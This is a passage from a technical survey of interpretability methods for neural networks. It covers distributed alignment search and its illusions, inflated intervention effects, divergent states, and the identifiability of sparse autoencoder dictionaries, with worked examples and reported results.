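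*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction (2026)* studies Qwen2.5-1.5B with a design that can detect this kind of code. It subtracts the average state for false affirmative sentences from the average for true ones to get a direction $t_A$, and does the same for negated sentences to get $t_N$. The sum $t_A + t_N$ points along what the two directions share. If they differ but have similar lengths, truth has opposite signs along $t_A - t_N$ in affirmative and negated sentences, just as $xy$ does in the example. Swapping both components from a negated sentence into an affirmative one would then copy the shared component correctly and the other with the wrong sign.

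Context can also matter over longer stretches of text. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation (2026)* reports that information a model represents as factual at the start of a conversation can later be represented as non-factual, and vice versa. General facts mostly kept their representation, so the model may have changed how it classified the statements under discussion rather than how it encodes factuality. Steering along a direction also had very different effects at different points in the conversation. This is better evidence that the code depends on context, although later layers may also have used the same direction differently.

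### A test for new cases

A subspace swap can handle a variable if one subspace holds every value of the variable, in the same place whatever else is in the input, and if the rest of the state stays the same when the value changes.

Let $x$ be the variable and $w$ everything else that varies. Two yeses mean that

$$Ph(x, w) = p(x) \quad\text{and}\quad (I - P)h(x, w) = q(w)$$

for some functions $p$ and $q$. The swap then produces $p(x_s) + q(w_b)$, which is exactly the state for the source's $x$ and the base's everything else. The reverse also holds. If the swap is exact for every pair, then $Ph$ can't depend on $w$, and $(I-P)h$ can't depend on $x$. The function $p$ can trace a line, a circle or a helix. The same argument covers oblique swaps, with $P$ as the oblique projection.

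The sign-flip code fails on the first question because $y$ changes how the first coordinate depends on $x$. An onion code also fails on it, because tokens at other positions move the state within the same subspace. A swap along the linear probe for character count fails on the second question because the other five dimensions also change with the count.

*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing (2023)* defines two similar properties in terms of information. A subspace *encapsulates* a concept if it holds nearly all the information about the concept, and removing the subspace *erases* the concept if what remains holds almost none. The entire state satisfies both definitions, so they don't guarantee a clean swap, which also requires the subspace to be free of anything else that varies.

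In practice, we can change only $x$ to see whether the rest of the state moves, or only $w$ to see whether the state moves within the subspace. Gupta and colleagues did something close to this by taking excerpts of web text that ended in a day of the week and replacing that day with each of the other six. The surrounding text shifted all seven days together *within* the weekday plane. Across excerpts, the states for a single day were scattered by 0.65 times the circle's radius, not much less than the 0.90 between neighbouring days. Subtracting each excerpt's average over the seven days reduced the scatter to 0.23.

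The weekday plane therefore also holds information about context. Within the plane, states for the same day in two unrelated texts would typically differ by about 0.9 times the circle's radius, as much as neighbouring days do. A swap between the texts would transfer this difference as well as the day. Adding the difference between the two days' average states would avoid this, but it requires knowing which day the base input contains. Prompts from a single template would hide the problem, because the context shift is nearly the same in all of them.

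## When a successful swap does not show where the variable is

DAS can find a subspace that the network doesn't use, so a swap may succeed through a route that ordinary inputs never activate. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives a minimal example of this and a case in a language model.

### A dormant pathway

Their small network takes a number $x$, stores it in three hidden neurons and outputs it again:

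$$h = x\,(1, 0, 1), \qquad \text{output} = 2h_2 + h_3.$$

Neuron 3 carries the value to the output. Neuron 1 also holds $x$, but it is *disconnected*, because the output does not depend on it. Neuron 2 would affect the output, but it is *dormant*, because it is zero on every input. The table shows what happens when the base input is 1 and the source is 5.

| Part swapped | New state | Output |
|---|---|---|
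| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Direction (1, −1, 0) | (3, −2, 1) | −3 |
| Plane of neurons 1 and 2 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Whole state | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

Swapping along (1, 1, 0) gives the source's output even though neuron 3 still holds the base's value. The two inputs differ by 4 in neuron 1, and the swap adds half of this difference to each of the first two neurons. Neuron 2 counts double in the output, so the 2 added there raises the output by 4. This works for every pair of numbers, so the direction has a perfect IIA, and testing more pairs would not reveal that it is misleading. Swapping the whole plane of neurons 1 and 2 would, because that swap has no effect.

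The language model example uses GPT-2 Small. The prompt says that Mary and John went to a store and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", which the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write the position of the repeated name (first or second) into the residual stream at the last token, and that heads in later layers use this to attend to the other name. The layer 8 MLP, a feed-forward block with 3,072 neurons, sits between these two groups of heads and seemed to contribute little. Its output has 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions of its neuron activations are disconnected.

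Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction in this MLP and one in the residual stream after layer 8. They then swapped the value along each direction between sentences that differed only in the order of the two names. The table gives the average drop in the model's preference for the correct name, both in logits and as a percentage of the original preference, where 100% means the preference is gone.

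| Part swapped | Drop in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that key later heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction gets most of its effect from a part that cannot affect the output by itself, as in the three-neuron network. The residual-stream direction doesn't depend on such a part. Ordinary overfitting is an unlikely explanation because the test sentences used new names and templates.

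Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. They expect such directions in any MLP that lies between two components communicating through the residual stream. The MLP's neurons receive the communicated feature, so some direction among them will correlate with it. The output weights can write to every direction of the residual stream, so some other direction among the neurons will write to the direction that the later component reads. DAS can find an effective direction by combining these two. They therefore recommend running DAS on the residual stream, which collects everything that earlier layers write at that token, and checking which components write to the learned direction and read from it.

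### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". They mainly argue that removing the disconnected part would also reject neuron 3, which everyone agrees carries the value. The output depends only on the state's component along (0, 2, 1). The part of neuron 3's direction along that line is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and using this shorter vector in the swap moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, 20% of the intended change.

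That 20% depends on leaving the shorter vector at its length of 0.45, whereas a subspace swap uses a vector of length 1. Rescaling the vector to length 1 removes the loss and makes the output 5, although Wu and colleagues expect it to make the loss larger. Their broader point still holds, because neither version of the test can pick out the right neuron in this network. The direction (1, 1, 0) also gives 5 with rescaling, and it keeps 40% of its effect without rescaling, twice as much as neuron 3.

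The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP's output has 768 dimensions instead of one. Wu and colleagues object there that changing 4.2% of answers amounts to finding nothing, and that a drop in preference can look large without affecting behaviour. If the probability of the correct name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%, the preference has halved but the answer is the same. Makelov and colleagues had already defended the measure in their original paper, arguing that several components share this signal, so three that each removed half of the preference would together change the answer. The low IIA still limits what the example shows, since a researcher who required a high IIA would have rejected the MLP direction.

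Another experiment by Makelov and colleagues is weaker evidence. They found directions that made a larger GPT-2 model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but they trained and tested each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues note that such a direction supports only the algorithm "return the source's answer".

The two groups agree on where GPT-2 holds the position of the repeated name. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and got an IIA of 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP. The groups still disagree about how to regard a pathway that a swap can activate but ordinary inputs don't. Wu and colleagues would see well-supported cases as "latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion".

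The three-neuron network can't settle this. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that after a suitable rotation of its hidden layer, (1, 1, 0) looks like the neuron that carries the value, and the other two axes look like a disconnected neuron and a dormant one. The only reason to favour neuron 3 is the decision to treat neurons as the basic units. They have better reasons in GPT-2, because attention heads and MLPs tend to do different work, and it would be surprising if every MLP along the route contained two strong signals that happened to cancel. The result with random weights seems the best argument, because if a direction exists whatever the MLP has learned, finding it can't show that the MLP has learned to hold the variable.

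### Effects larger than the whole state's

In the MLP of GPT-2, one direction had a much larger effect than the whole layer. Tanyel and Ayvaz explain when this can happen. Let $z$ be the log odds of the source's answer over the base's, let $g$ be the gradient of $z$ with respect to the state, and let $\Delta = h_s - h_b$. To first order, swapping a subspace changes $z$ by $\langle g, P\Delta\rangle$, and

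$$\langle g, \Delta\rangle = \langle g, P\Delta\rangle + \langle g, (I-P)\Delta\rangle.$$

The effects of patching the two orthogonal parts add up to the effect of patching the whole state, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the other changes the output in the opposite direction. In the three-neuron network, patching along (1, 1, 0) changes the output by 4, patching along (1, −1, 0) changes it by −4, and patching neuron 3 changes it by 4, so patching the whole state changes it by 4.

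For a single pair of inputs, the direction with the largest effect lies halfway between $g$ and $\Delta$. If the angle between them is $\theta$, its effect is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

times that of the whole state. In the three-neuron network, $\theta$ is about 72 degrees, so some direction would raise the output from 1 to 9.3 when the source's own output is 5. As $\theta$ approaches 90 degrees, the effect of the whole state shrinks to nothing, but the best direction still has an effect of $\frac{1}{2}\|g\|\|\Delta\|$. A dormant pathway is this extreme case.

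Tanyel and Ayvaz first measured the excess in the last state before the output, where patching the whole state gives exactly the source's output. In tasks with two possible answers, all pairs have nearly the same gradient direction, so one angle describes the whole dataset. The median angle was 79.7 degrees. At that angle, according to the formula, the effect can be up to 3.3 times that of patching the whole state.

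On a task about the sentiment of a film review, swapping the subspace found by DAS with cross-entropy had 2.0 to 4.8 times the effect of swapping the whole state across six small models. Over all tasks, in fourteen models with up to 32 billion parameters, the median ratio for each model was between 1.64 and 3.00.

The problem drew attention after Tigges and colleagues reported in 2024 that a learned sentiment direction scored 109.8% in Pythia-1.4B, at a site where patching the whole state scores exactly 100%. Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the experiment and got 114.7%, but with an uncertainty range of 85.0% to 137.4%, so the excess over 100% in this example may be due to chance.

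A second variable that changes along with the target could also push the output back, which would make the excess legitimate. Tanyel and Ayvaz checked this on tasks where the model must choose a singular or plural verb. The subjects in the original pairs differ in both number and meaning, such as "minister" and "senators". With new pairs that differ only in number, the excess was about the same (model medians of 1.20 to 2.14, compared with 1.17 to 2.09 for the original pairs).

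### Changing only the objective

Cross-entropy keeps falling until the source's answer has a probability of 1, so it rewards DAS for pushing the output further than the source input does. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions from the same random starting points with two other objectives, one of which was the squared difference between the effect of the swap and the effect of changing the input. Directions trained with this objective had effects a median of 3.0% away from the effect of changing the input.

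The other objective comes from CDAS, a method Bao and colleagues proposed in 2026. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, to compare the model's probabilities for every possible next token after the swap with those from the source run. With this objective, the median effect for each model was 0.91 to 1.06 times that of swapping the whole state, although individual cases ranged from −0.15 to 1.95. Only the objective differed, so most of the excess must come from cross-entropy.

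Inside the network, training a swap to match the source's output is not enough, because a single site usually carries only part of the effect of changing the input. Training for the full effect therefore favors directions that get the rest from elsewhere. With squared error aimed at the full effect, the learned directions exceeded whole-state patching by a median of 9% of the full effect, similar to the 11% with cross-entropy. The CDAS objective still produced effects at 3,720 sites where whole-state patching had no clear effect, compared with 4,300 for cross-entropy.

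The excess largely disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz used the effect of whole-state patching at the same site as the target for the squared error. This fix is useful, but a match between the two effects is then no longer independent evidence, because training enforces it.

### A check against the whole state

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose reporting the effect of every learned intervention next to the effect of patching the whole state at the same site. They would patch the whole state both alone and together with another part of the sentence, and use the larger effect. If the learned intervention has a larger effect than this, they would attribute the excess to the objective used to train the intervention. If whole-state patching has no effect, the learned intervention's effect is not evidence that the network uses the site.

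They also recommend repeating the swap with all later attention weights frozen at their values from the base run, to test whether the direction works by changing what the model attends to. The whole check takes at most five model runs per pair.

The table shows the effects of applying it in Qwen2.5-0.5B to the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it", with a negative review as the source. Each effect is given as a share of the full effect of changing the input.

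| Site | Whole state | DAS | DAS, attention frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Last state before the output | 1.00 | 2.98 | 2.98 |

Little of the sentiment reaches the output through "cherished" at layer 10. The direction DAS learns there works mostly by making the last token attend more to that word. A map based on DAS alone would still show "cherished" at layer 10 as a more important site than "sweet" at layer 8.

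In the six small models, DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. Freezing attention removed 58% of the total excess over whole-state patching, but only 10% of the total whole-state effect. The excess can also raise accuracy. At 8,800 of those sites, DAS produced the source's answer significantly more often than whole-state patching did, with a median accuracy of 0.33 for DAS and 0.16 for whole-state patching.

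The check only makes sense for pairs in which copying the entire state should give the predicted output. In the equality task, with BBCD as the base and ABCC as the source, swapping only the left equality gives "true". Copying the whole state also swaps the right equality, which changes the output back to "false", so a correct subspace has to give the predicted output more often than the whole state does. An experiment needs such pairs to show that a subspace isolates a variable, and it also needs pairs that differ only in that variable to show that the subspace's effect is not inflated.

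The size of an effect also does not settle where a variable is. Suppose a test rejects any direction whose effect is larger than that of swapping the whole state. The direction (1, 1, 0) would pass, because its effect is exactly the same as the whole state's. The residual-stream direction in GPT-2 would fail, because its effect is larger (140.7% against 123.6%), even though Makelov and colleagues traced it to the heads that write and read the position of the repeated name.

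### States that the network never produces

Every ordinary state of the three-neuron network is a multiple of (1, 0, 1), but swapping along (1, 1, 0) produces (3, 2, 1). *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* calls such states *divergent* and proves that swaps almost inevitably create them. Suppose the ordinary states fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. Only a box whose edges run along the swapped coordinates contains the results of swaps between every pair of its states. The paper also reports measurable divergence in practice from Boundless DAS, SAE reconstructions, and adding average differences between classes.

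A divergent state is harmless if the later layers respond to it as they would to an ordinary one. For example, swapping neuron 3 gives (1, 0, 5), which is also divergent but differs from the source's state only in neuron 1, which does not affect the output. Divergence is harmful if it causes changes that appear only in other contexts, or if it activates a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that is inactive on ordinary inputs of that kind.

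Whether a divergence is harmful depends on what a researcher wants to claim. The state (3, 2, 1) gives the same output as the source's state, so it doesn't weaken a claim about the output, but it undermines a claim about which neurons carry the value.

Another small network from the same paper shows both kinds of harm. It assigns an input to class A if any of three ReLU neurons is active, and to class B otherwise. The first two neurons detect class A, while the third computes $\max(0,\ h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$, which is zero on every ordinary state. Adding the average difference between the classes to the class B state (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The network now outputs A, as intended, but only because the third neuron is active, while the two neurons that normally detect class A are inactive.

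In an extended version, a later layer also receives a number that represents the context. The third neuron's activity still produces A when this number is below 0.75, but between 0.75 and 1 it produces a third class, C, which ordinary inputs never produce in that range. A researcher who tested only contexts below 0.75 would miss this error.

The proposed remedy is to train DAS to produce more ordinary states. For each swap, the method averages the states of real inputs that have the combination of variable values the swap should create. An additional loss, the *counterfactual latent loss*, penalizes the distance and the angle between the swapped state and this average. In the Alpaca experiment on prices, a small weight on this loss reduced divergence without lowering the IIA.

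A modified version, which compares only the parts of the state that hold causal variables, worked without the usual DAS loss in a synthetic task with ten classes. It reduced divergence (how far the swapped states would have to move to match the ordinary ones) from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA stayed above 99%. The learned subspaces also transferred better to classes left out of training.

The loss reduces harmless and harmful divergence alike, and a small divergence can still activate a hidden pathway. Measuring the size of an edit doesn't reliably reveal a hidden pathway either because, as Tanyel and Ayvaz point out, a swap never moves the base state further than the distance between the two original states. The remedy also needs real inputs with the desired combination of values, and these may not exist for the unusual combinations that swaps are often meant to test.

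### Does superposition make these problems more likely?

None of these papers tests the effect of superposition, so the answer has to be inferred from the geometry.

The link is clearest for divergent states. Suppose features vary independently between 0 and 1. If their directions are orthogonal, the possible states fill a box, and a swap along the feature directions never leaves it. If the directions overlap, the shape is no longer a box under any rotation. For three directions at 120 degrees, it is a hexagon, and swapping along any single line produces states outside it for some pairs, as in the earlier example. Swapping a subspace that contains all the overlapping features would avoid the problem.

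Superposition probably also contributes to inflated effects but is unlikely to be the main cause. If two features have cosine similarity $c$, a later layer that reads the first without interference from the second must use a probe tilted away from the first feature's direction by an angle whose cosine is $\sqrt{1-c^2}$. By the formula above, a similarity of 0.6 would let the effect exceed that of the whole state by at most 12.5%, and an effect three times that of the whole state would require a similarity of 0.98. The large angles that Tanyel and Ayvaz measured more likely arise because the two inputs also differ in ways that don't affect the answer, which would happen with orthogonal features too.

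Dormant pathways don't require superposition, since the three-neuron network stores only one feature. But superposition could make them more common. When a layer stores many sparse features, most are inactive on the inputs of any one task, but later layers still respond to their directions. Each of those directions is dormant for that task, and DAS could combine it with a disconnected direction. One could test this in toy networks with known feature directions by adding features while keeping the task and width fixed.

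## Overcomplete dictionaries and what they would need

A subspace swap describes the state with $n$ coordinates, so it can't give every feature its own coordinate in a layer that stores more than $n$ features. An alternative is to use an *overcomplete dictionary*, a list of $m > n$ directions, and describe each state as a sparse sum of them. Researchers usually learn the dictionary by training an SAE.

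### Editing one coefficient

Let $A$ be the matrix with the directions $a_1, \dots, a_m$ as its columns. An encoder turns the state $h$ into a list of coefficients $z$, most of them zero, so that $Az$ approximates $h$. To edit the state, we change the list to $z'$ and add the difference:

$$h' = h + A(z' - z).$$

Using $Az'$ as the new state would throw away the remainder $h - Az$, which the dictionary doesn't explain and which can be large. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B that explained 85% of the variance, so the remainder was typically about 0.39 times as long as the state's deviation from its average. Adding the difference $A(z' - z)$ to $h$ keeps the base's remainder.

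To transplant feature $i$, we change only its coefficient:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_b + \big(z_i(h_s) - z_i(h_b)\big)\,a_i.$$

If states follow the additive model and the directions and coefficients are correct, this is exactly the ideal edit. It works for every feature and every pair of inputs, however much the directions overlap. No linear swap can achieve this when $m > n$.

Now suppose that the dictionary contains $\hat a_i$ instead of $a_i$, and that the encoder measures a change of $\hat D_i$ instead of the true $D_i$. The error is then

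$$(\hat D_i - D_i)\,\hat a_i + D_i(\hat a_i - a_i).$$

The first term comes from wrong coefficients and the second from a wrong direction. Researchers often count a learned direction as a match if its cosine similarity with the true one is at least 0.7 or 0.8. For unit vectors, the second term is 0.63 times as long as the intended change at a similarity of 0.8, and 0.77 times as long at 0.7. In the 120-degree example, the ordinary swap along $a_1$ had an error of only 0.5. Below a similarity of 0.5, an edit with the right coefficient produces a larger error than making no edit.

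### Why the edited state may decode differently

Geiger and colleagues define swaps of distributed variables through a *bijective* translation, in which every state corresponds to exactly one list of coordinates and vice versa. A rotation is bijective, so if we set a rotated coordinate to 5, rotate back and then rotate again, the coordinate is still 5. With an overcomplete dictionary, many lists of coefficients produce the same state, so a coefficient we set to 5 may have a different value after we convert the list to a state and back.

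Suppose a dictionary has three directions in a plane, $a_1 = (1, 0)$, $a_2 = (0, 1)$ and $a_3 = (0.71, 0.71)$. Only feature 2 is active in the base and only feature 1 in the source, each with value 1. Transplanting feature 1 changes the base's feature values from (0, 1, 0) to (1, 1, 0), so the new state is (1, 1). But this state also equals $1.41\,a_3$. Basis pursuit, which chooses the feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values, returns (0, 0, 1.41), because 1.41 is less than 2. Features 1 and 2 are both 0 in this encoding, although the edit was meant to leave both at 1.

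Anyone who then tried to remove feature 1 would find nothing to remove. More seriously, the network may decode the state the same way. If features 1 and 2 never occur together in ordinary text, it would make sense for later layers to treat (1, 1) as feature 3. If they often occur together and feature 3 is rare, basis pursuit decodes the state incorrectly and the edit worked as intended. We can't tell from the directions alone which of these is the case.

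Re-encoding recovers an edited list with at most $k$ nonzero entries if no other list that sparse gives the same state and if the encoder finds the edited list. In the example, lists with one nonzero entry are unique but lists with two are not. If the base already has $k$ active features, an edit that switches on another produces a list with $k + 1$ nonzero entries, which an SAE that keeps only the $k$ largest coefficients can't return.

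An edit of this kind can therefore locate a variable only if four conditions hold. The dictionary has to contain the right directions, and the encoder has to find the right coefficients. The edited state should be one that the network could produce, or at least one that later layers treat like such a state. There also has to be evidence that the network uses the feature.

### Finding the right directions

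States alone don't determine a dictionary. As Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out, for any invertible $m \times m$ matrix $M$,

$$Az = (AM)(M^{-1}z),$$

so $AM$ fits the states just as well as $A$ does. Sparsity rules out most of these alternatives, because $M^{-1}z$ usually has many nonzero entries.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, proved that sparsity can be enough to identify a dictionary. They assume that every state is exactly a nonnegative combination of at most $k$ out of $m$ directions, that any $2k$ of these directions are well separated, and that every set of $k$ features occurs together with sufficiently varied values. Under these assumptions, any dictionary that describes every state exactly and has similarly well-separated directions needs at least $k$ active coefficients for some state. If it has fewer than $m$ directions, some state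 needs at least $2k$ active coefficients. If it has $m$ directions and no state needs more than $k$ of them, it is the original dictionary, possibly in a different order.

Their intuition is that merging "tree" and "sidewalk" into one direction could save a dictionary entry, but describing a tree on its own would then take twice as many coefficients, one for the merged direction and one for "no sidewalk".

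The assumption about combinations is strong and excludes features that can't occur together, such as those for the identity of the previous word. The theorem doesn't rule out dictionaries with more than $m$ directions, and nobody knows $m$ for a language model.

Learned dictionaries are also likely to be too small and only approximately right. Peng and colleagues' second theorem covers a dictionary with $s < m$ directions whose error is within a constant factor of the best possible. Such a dictionary recovers every feature that is active more often than a constant times the combined frequency of all features beyond the $s$ most common. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature falls as $1/i^2$, the theorem guarantees recovery of on the order of $\sqrt{s}$ features, or 256 for a dictionary of 65,536 if we ignore the constant. In their simulations, dictionaries recovered a much larger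 share.

This theorem assumes that no feature always accompanies another, but many features do. Every text about jazz is also about music. Let the parent feature (music) have value $f_p$ and direction $a_p$, and let the child (jazz) have $f_c$ and $a_c$. For any $\lambda \geq 0$,

$$f_p a_p + f_c a_c = (f_p + \lambda f_c)\,a_p + f_c\,(a_c - \lambda a_p).$$

The coefficients on the two sides are active on exactly the same texts, so neither reconstruction error nor the number of active coefficients can distinguish the two descriptions. Peng and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, a large enough dictionary still recovers *when* the parent and the child are active. That is enough to detect jazz but not to edit it, because with $\lambda = 1$, removing one unit of jazz by the right-hand description also adds one unit of music. Likewise, a city's country implies its continent, so using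 a dictionary to edit the country could change the continent by an amount that the data doesn't determine.

Tests of the theory used two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, and SAEs with 512 to 131,072 directions. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-direction SAEs had a match, at a cosine similarity of 0.7, in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions, compared with a median of 1% for principal components. One feature, for words that begin with "a", became harder to find as the SAE grew and then easier again at the largest sizes. This pattern disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many active coefficients ($k$) as the largest, so some of the instability that others have reported may come from a badly chosen $k$.

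This is good evidence that SAEs find something stable. But a bias shared by all SAEs would also make them agree, and Peng and colleagues did not edit any states.

Agreement is weaker in some other settings. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a common test of training several SAEs on the same data from different random starting points and pairing up their directions. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) ran such comparisons on the vision model DINOv2. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries of increasing size, explained 95% of the variance with 32 active coefficients, but agreement between starting points was only 0.67 on each of two measures. Two SAEs can evidently describe the same states well with noticeably different directions.

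Synthetic data lets researchers compare learned directions with the true ones. Korznikov and colleagues generated states of width 100 from 3,200 random directions, with 20 active on average, and gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When all features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions, and one of them found only 3. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of coefficients for every input, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common features.

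We would expect the bias towards common features from Peng and colleagues' theorem, and their SAEs were also TopK. The test is hard, though, because with 20 active features in 100 dimensions, even a probe along the true direction is typically off by about $\sqrt{20/100} = 0.45$.

Two theoretical results described by Shi and colleagues give reasons to expect such failures. Cui and colleagues found that the best solutions to the SAE objective match the true features only under strict sparsity conditions. Tang and colleagues showed that several different dictionaries can satisfy the objectives of SAEs and related methods. Both results concern idealized models, so they explain how training can go wrong but don't show that it always does.

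### Finding the right coefficients

A standard SAE encoder multiplies the state by a matrix, adds a bias and applies an activation function. By the earlier result on activation functions, this is still linear decoding, as Vompa points out. Sparse optimization instead solves a new problem for each state, usually by repeating the step

$$z \leftarrow S\big(z + \eta A^\top (h - Az)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size and $S$ moves every coefficient slightly towards zero, stopping at zero. Each step reads what the current coefficients fail to explain and corrects them. If we start from $z = 0$, the first step reads the state along every direction and applies a threshold, much as an SAE encoder does.

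For the three directions at 120 degrees, further steps bring the coefficients closer to their correct values. Suppose features 1 and 2 are active, so the state is $a_1 + a_2$. With $\eta = 1$, no negative coefficients and negligible shrinkage, the first step gives (½, ½, 0), the same as the ReLU readings. This leaves half the state unexplained, and reading that half adds ¼ to each active coefficient. The second step therefore gives (¾, ¾, 0), the third gives (⅞, ⅞, 0), and later steps approach the correct (1, 1, 0).

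However, better decoding can't make up for a bad dictionary. Barin-Pacela and colleagues froze the directions of trained SAEs and replaced the encoder with FISTA, a faster version of this procedure. Recovery hardly improved, whether FISTA started from zero or from the SAE's own coefficients. Sparse decoding had worked well with the true directions, so the learned directions were the main problem.

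They also tried *dictionary learning*, which alternates between solving for the coefficients and updating the directions. With 100 features, 10 of them active, in 47 dimensions, the correlation between learned and true coefficients rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 once the method had 1,000 training examples. More data did not close the gap for SAEs. But with 5,000 features, dictionary learning also failed, and its directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones. An edit of the intended length along such a direction would have an error 1.22 times that length.

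On text classification with Gemma 2 2B, dictionary learning beat a TopK SAE on all eight datasets, by an average of 1.2 percentage points. Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text, so they couldn't test whether the larger gap on new combinations also exists in language models. That gap may matter less for a single swap, because the encoder takes only the ordinary base and source states as input.

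Vompa tested two SAEs that refine their coefficients over several steps. One starts from a TopK encoder's output. At each step, it corrects all the coefficients at once and then keeps the $k$ largest. The other uses matching pursuit. The table gives the variance each SAE explains in the vision model CLIP, and the rise in Qwen3-4B's prediction loss when the reconstruction replaces the state.

| Encoder | Variance explained, CLIP | Rise in loss, Qwen3-4B |
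|---|---|---|
| TopK, one pass | 0.700 | 0.100 |
| Joint correction, 4 steps | 0.751 | 0.098 |
| Joint correction, 16 steps | 0.758 | 0.132 |
| Matching pursuit, 32 steps | 0.762 | 0.041 |

In Qwen3-4B, a few coefficients are much larger than the rest. Vompa suggests that matching pursuit does well there because it removes these first, before they can distort the reading of smaller ones. All four encoders explained about 99.9% of the variance in Qwen3-4B, so explained variance would not have shown the difference in loss.

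A better reconstruction doesn't imply better coefficients, though. Shi and colleagues report that on synthetic data with known features, matching-pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but score poorly on finding the features. These SAEs lower their reconstruction error by using the overlaps between true directions, which makes their coefficients a poor guide to which feature to swap.

### Keeping the edited state readable

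Correct directions and coefficients still leave the question of how later layers read the new state. The bound by Miller and colleagues described earlier grows with $\overline{\mu^2}$, the average squared overlap between two different directions. If the network reads each feature along its own direction and an edit changes one feature by $\delta$, the squares of the shifts in all the other readings add up, on average, to

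$$\delta^2 (m - 1)\,\overline{\mu^2}.$$

Training can't eliminate the overlap, because $(m-1)\,\overline{\mu^2}$ is at least $(m-n)/n$, the interference floor given earlier. Their SAE has 65,536 directions in a layer of width 2,304, so the total squared shift in the other readings can't fall below about $27\delta^2$. The effect is probably small, since at the floor each reading shifts by only about $0.02\delta$, and a later layer with thresholds might ignore nearly all of these shifts.

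To reduce the overlap, Miller and colleagues add a penalty to the SAE's reconstruction loss,

$$\lambda \sum_{i > j} \langle a_i, a_j\rangle^2,$$

computed at each step on 1,024 randomly chosen directions. Here $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty, between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-4}$. After training the SAE this way, they froze its directions, inserted it after layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers, and fine-tuned the model's attention weights and the SAE's encoder on mathematical problems. Later layers received only the SAE's reconstruction, a sum of at most 20 directions, so these edits had no remainder to preserve.

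The fine-tuned models solved test problems about equally well with and without the penalty. To look for side effects of the name swaps described earlier, Miller and colleagues compared which SAE features were active while the model wrote its original and edited answers. Less overlap did not consistently mean fewer side effects. The divergence in active features was 0.214 with the strongest penalty and 0.222 without one, but 0.254 and 0.235 with the milder penalties.

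In one test, replacing the feature for the name "Mike" with a feature for aquariums made the model write about "Aquaman" instead, but it still calculated the right answer. Its later layers had turned an odd combination of features into something sensible, as they must for an edit to work.

But those layers had been trained to work with this dictionary. The experiment shows that a model can adapt to nearly orthogonal features and that name swaps then work more often. Because it doesn't show how an unmodified model stores its features, we can't use it to locate variables in such a model. The penalty also makes the dictionary less accurate if the model represents related features with overlapping directions, as networks trained on correlated data do.

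### Showing that the network uses the feature

SAEs often score well on tests of whether their features are interpretable or useful for edits. Korznikov and colleagues tested how much those scores depend on learning the directions. They trained SAEs with either the directions or the encoder's weights frozen at random values. In a third version, the directions could change during training, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

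The third version nearly matched ordinary SAEs in the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. It scored 0.87 for interpretability, as judged by a language model, compared with 0.90 for the SAEs, and 0.69 compared with 0.72 for detecting a concept from a single coefficient. On RAVEL's test of changing one fact without changing others, it scored 0.73 compared with 0.72.

Learned directions are still better than random ones. With fully frozen directions, the RAVEL score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for ordinary SAEs. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction still has a component of length 0.6 that can point anywhere orthogonal to that start. A direction that starts out orthogonal to a feature can therefore reach a similarity of 0.6 to it, while two random directions at this width typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

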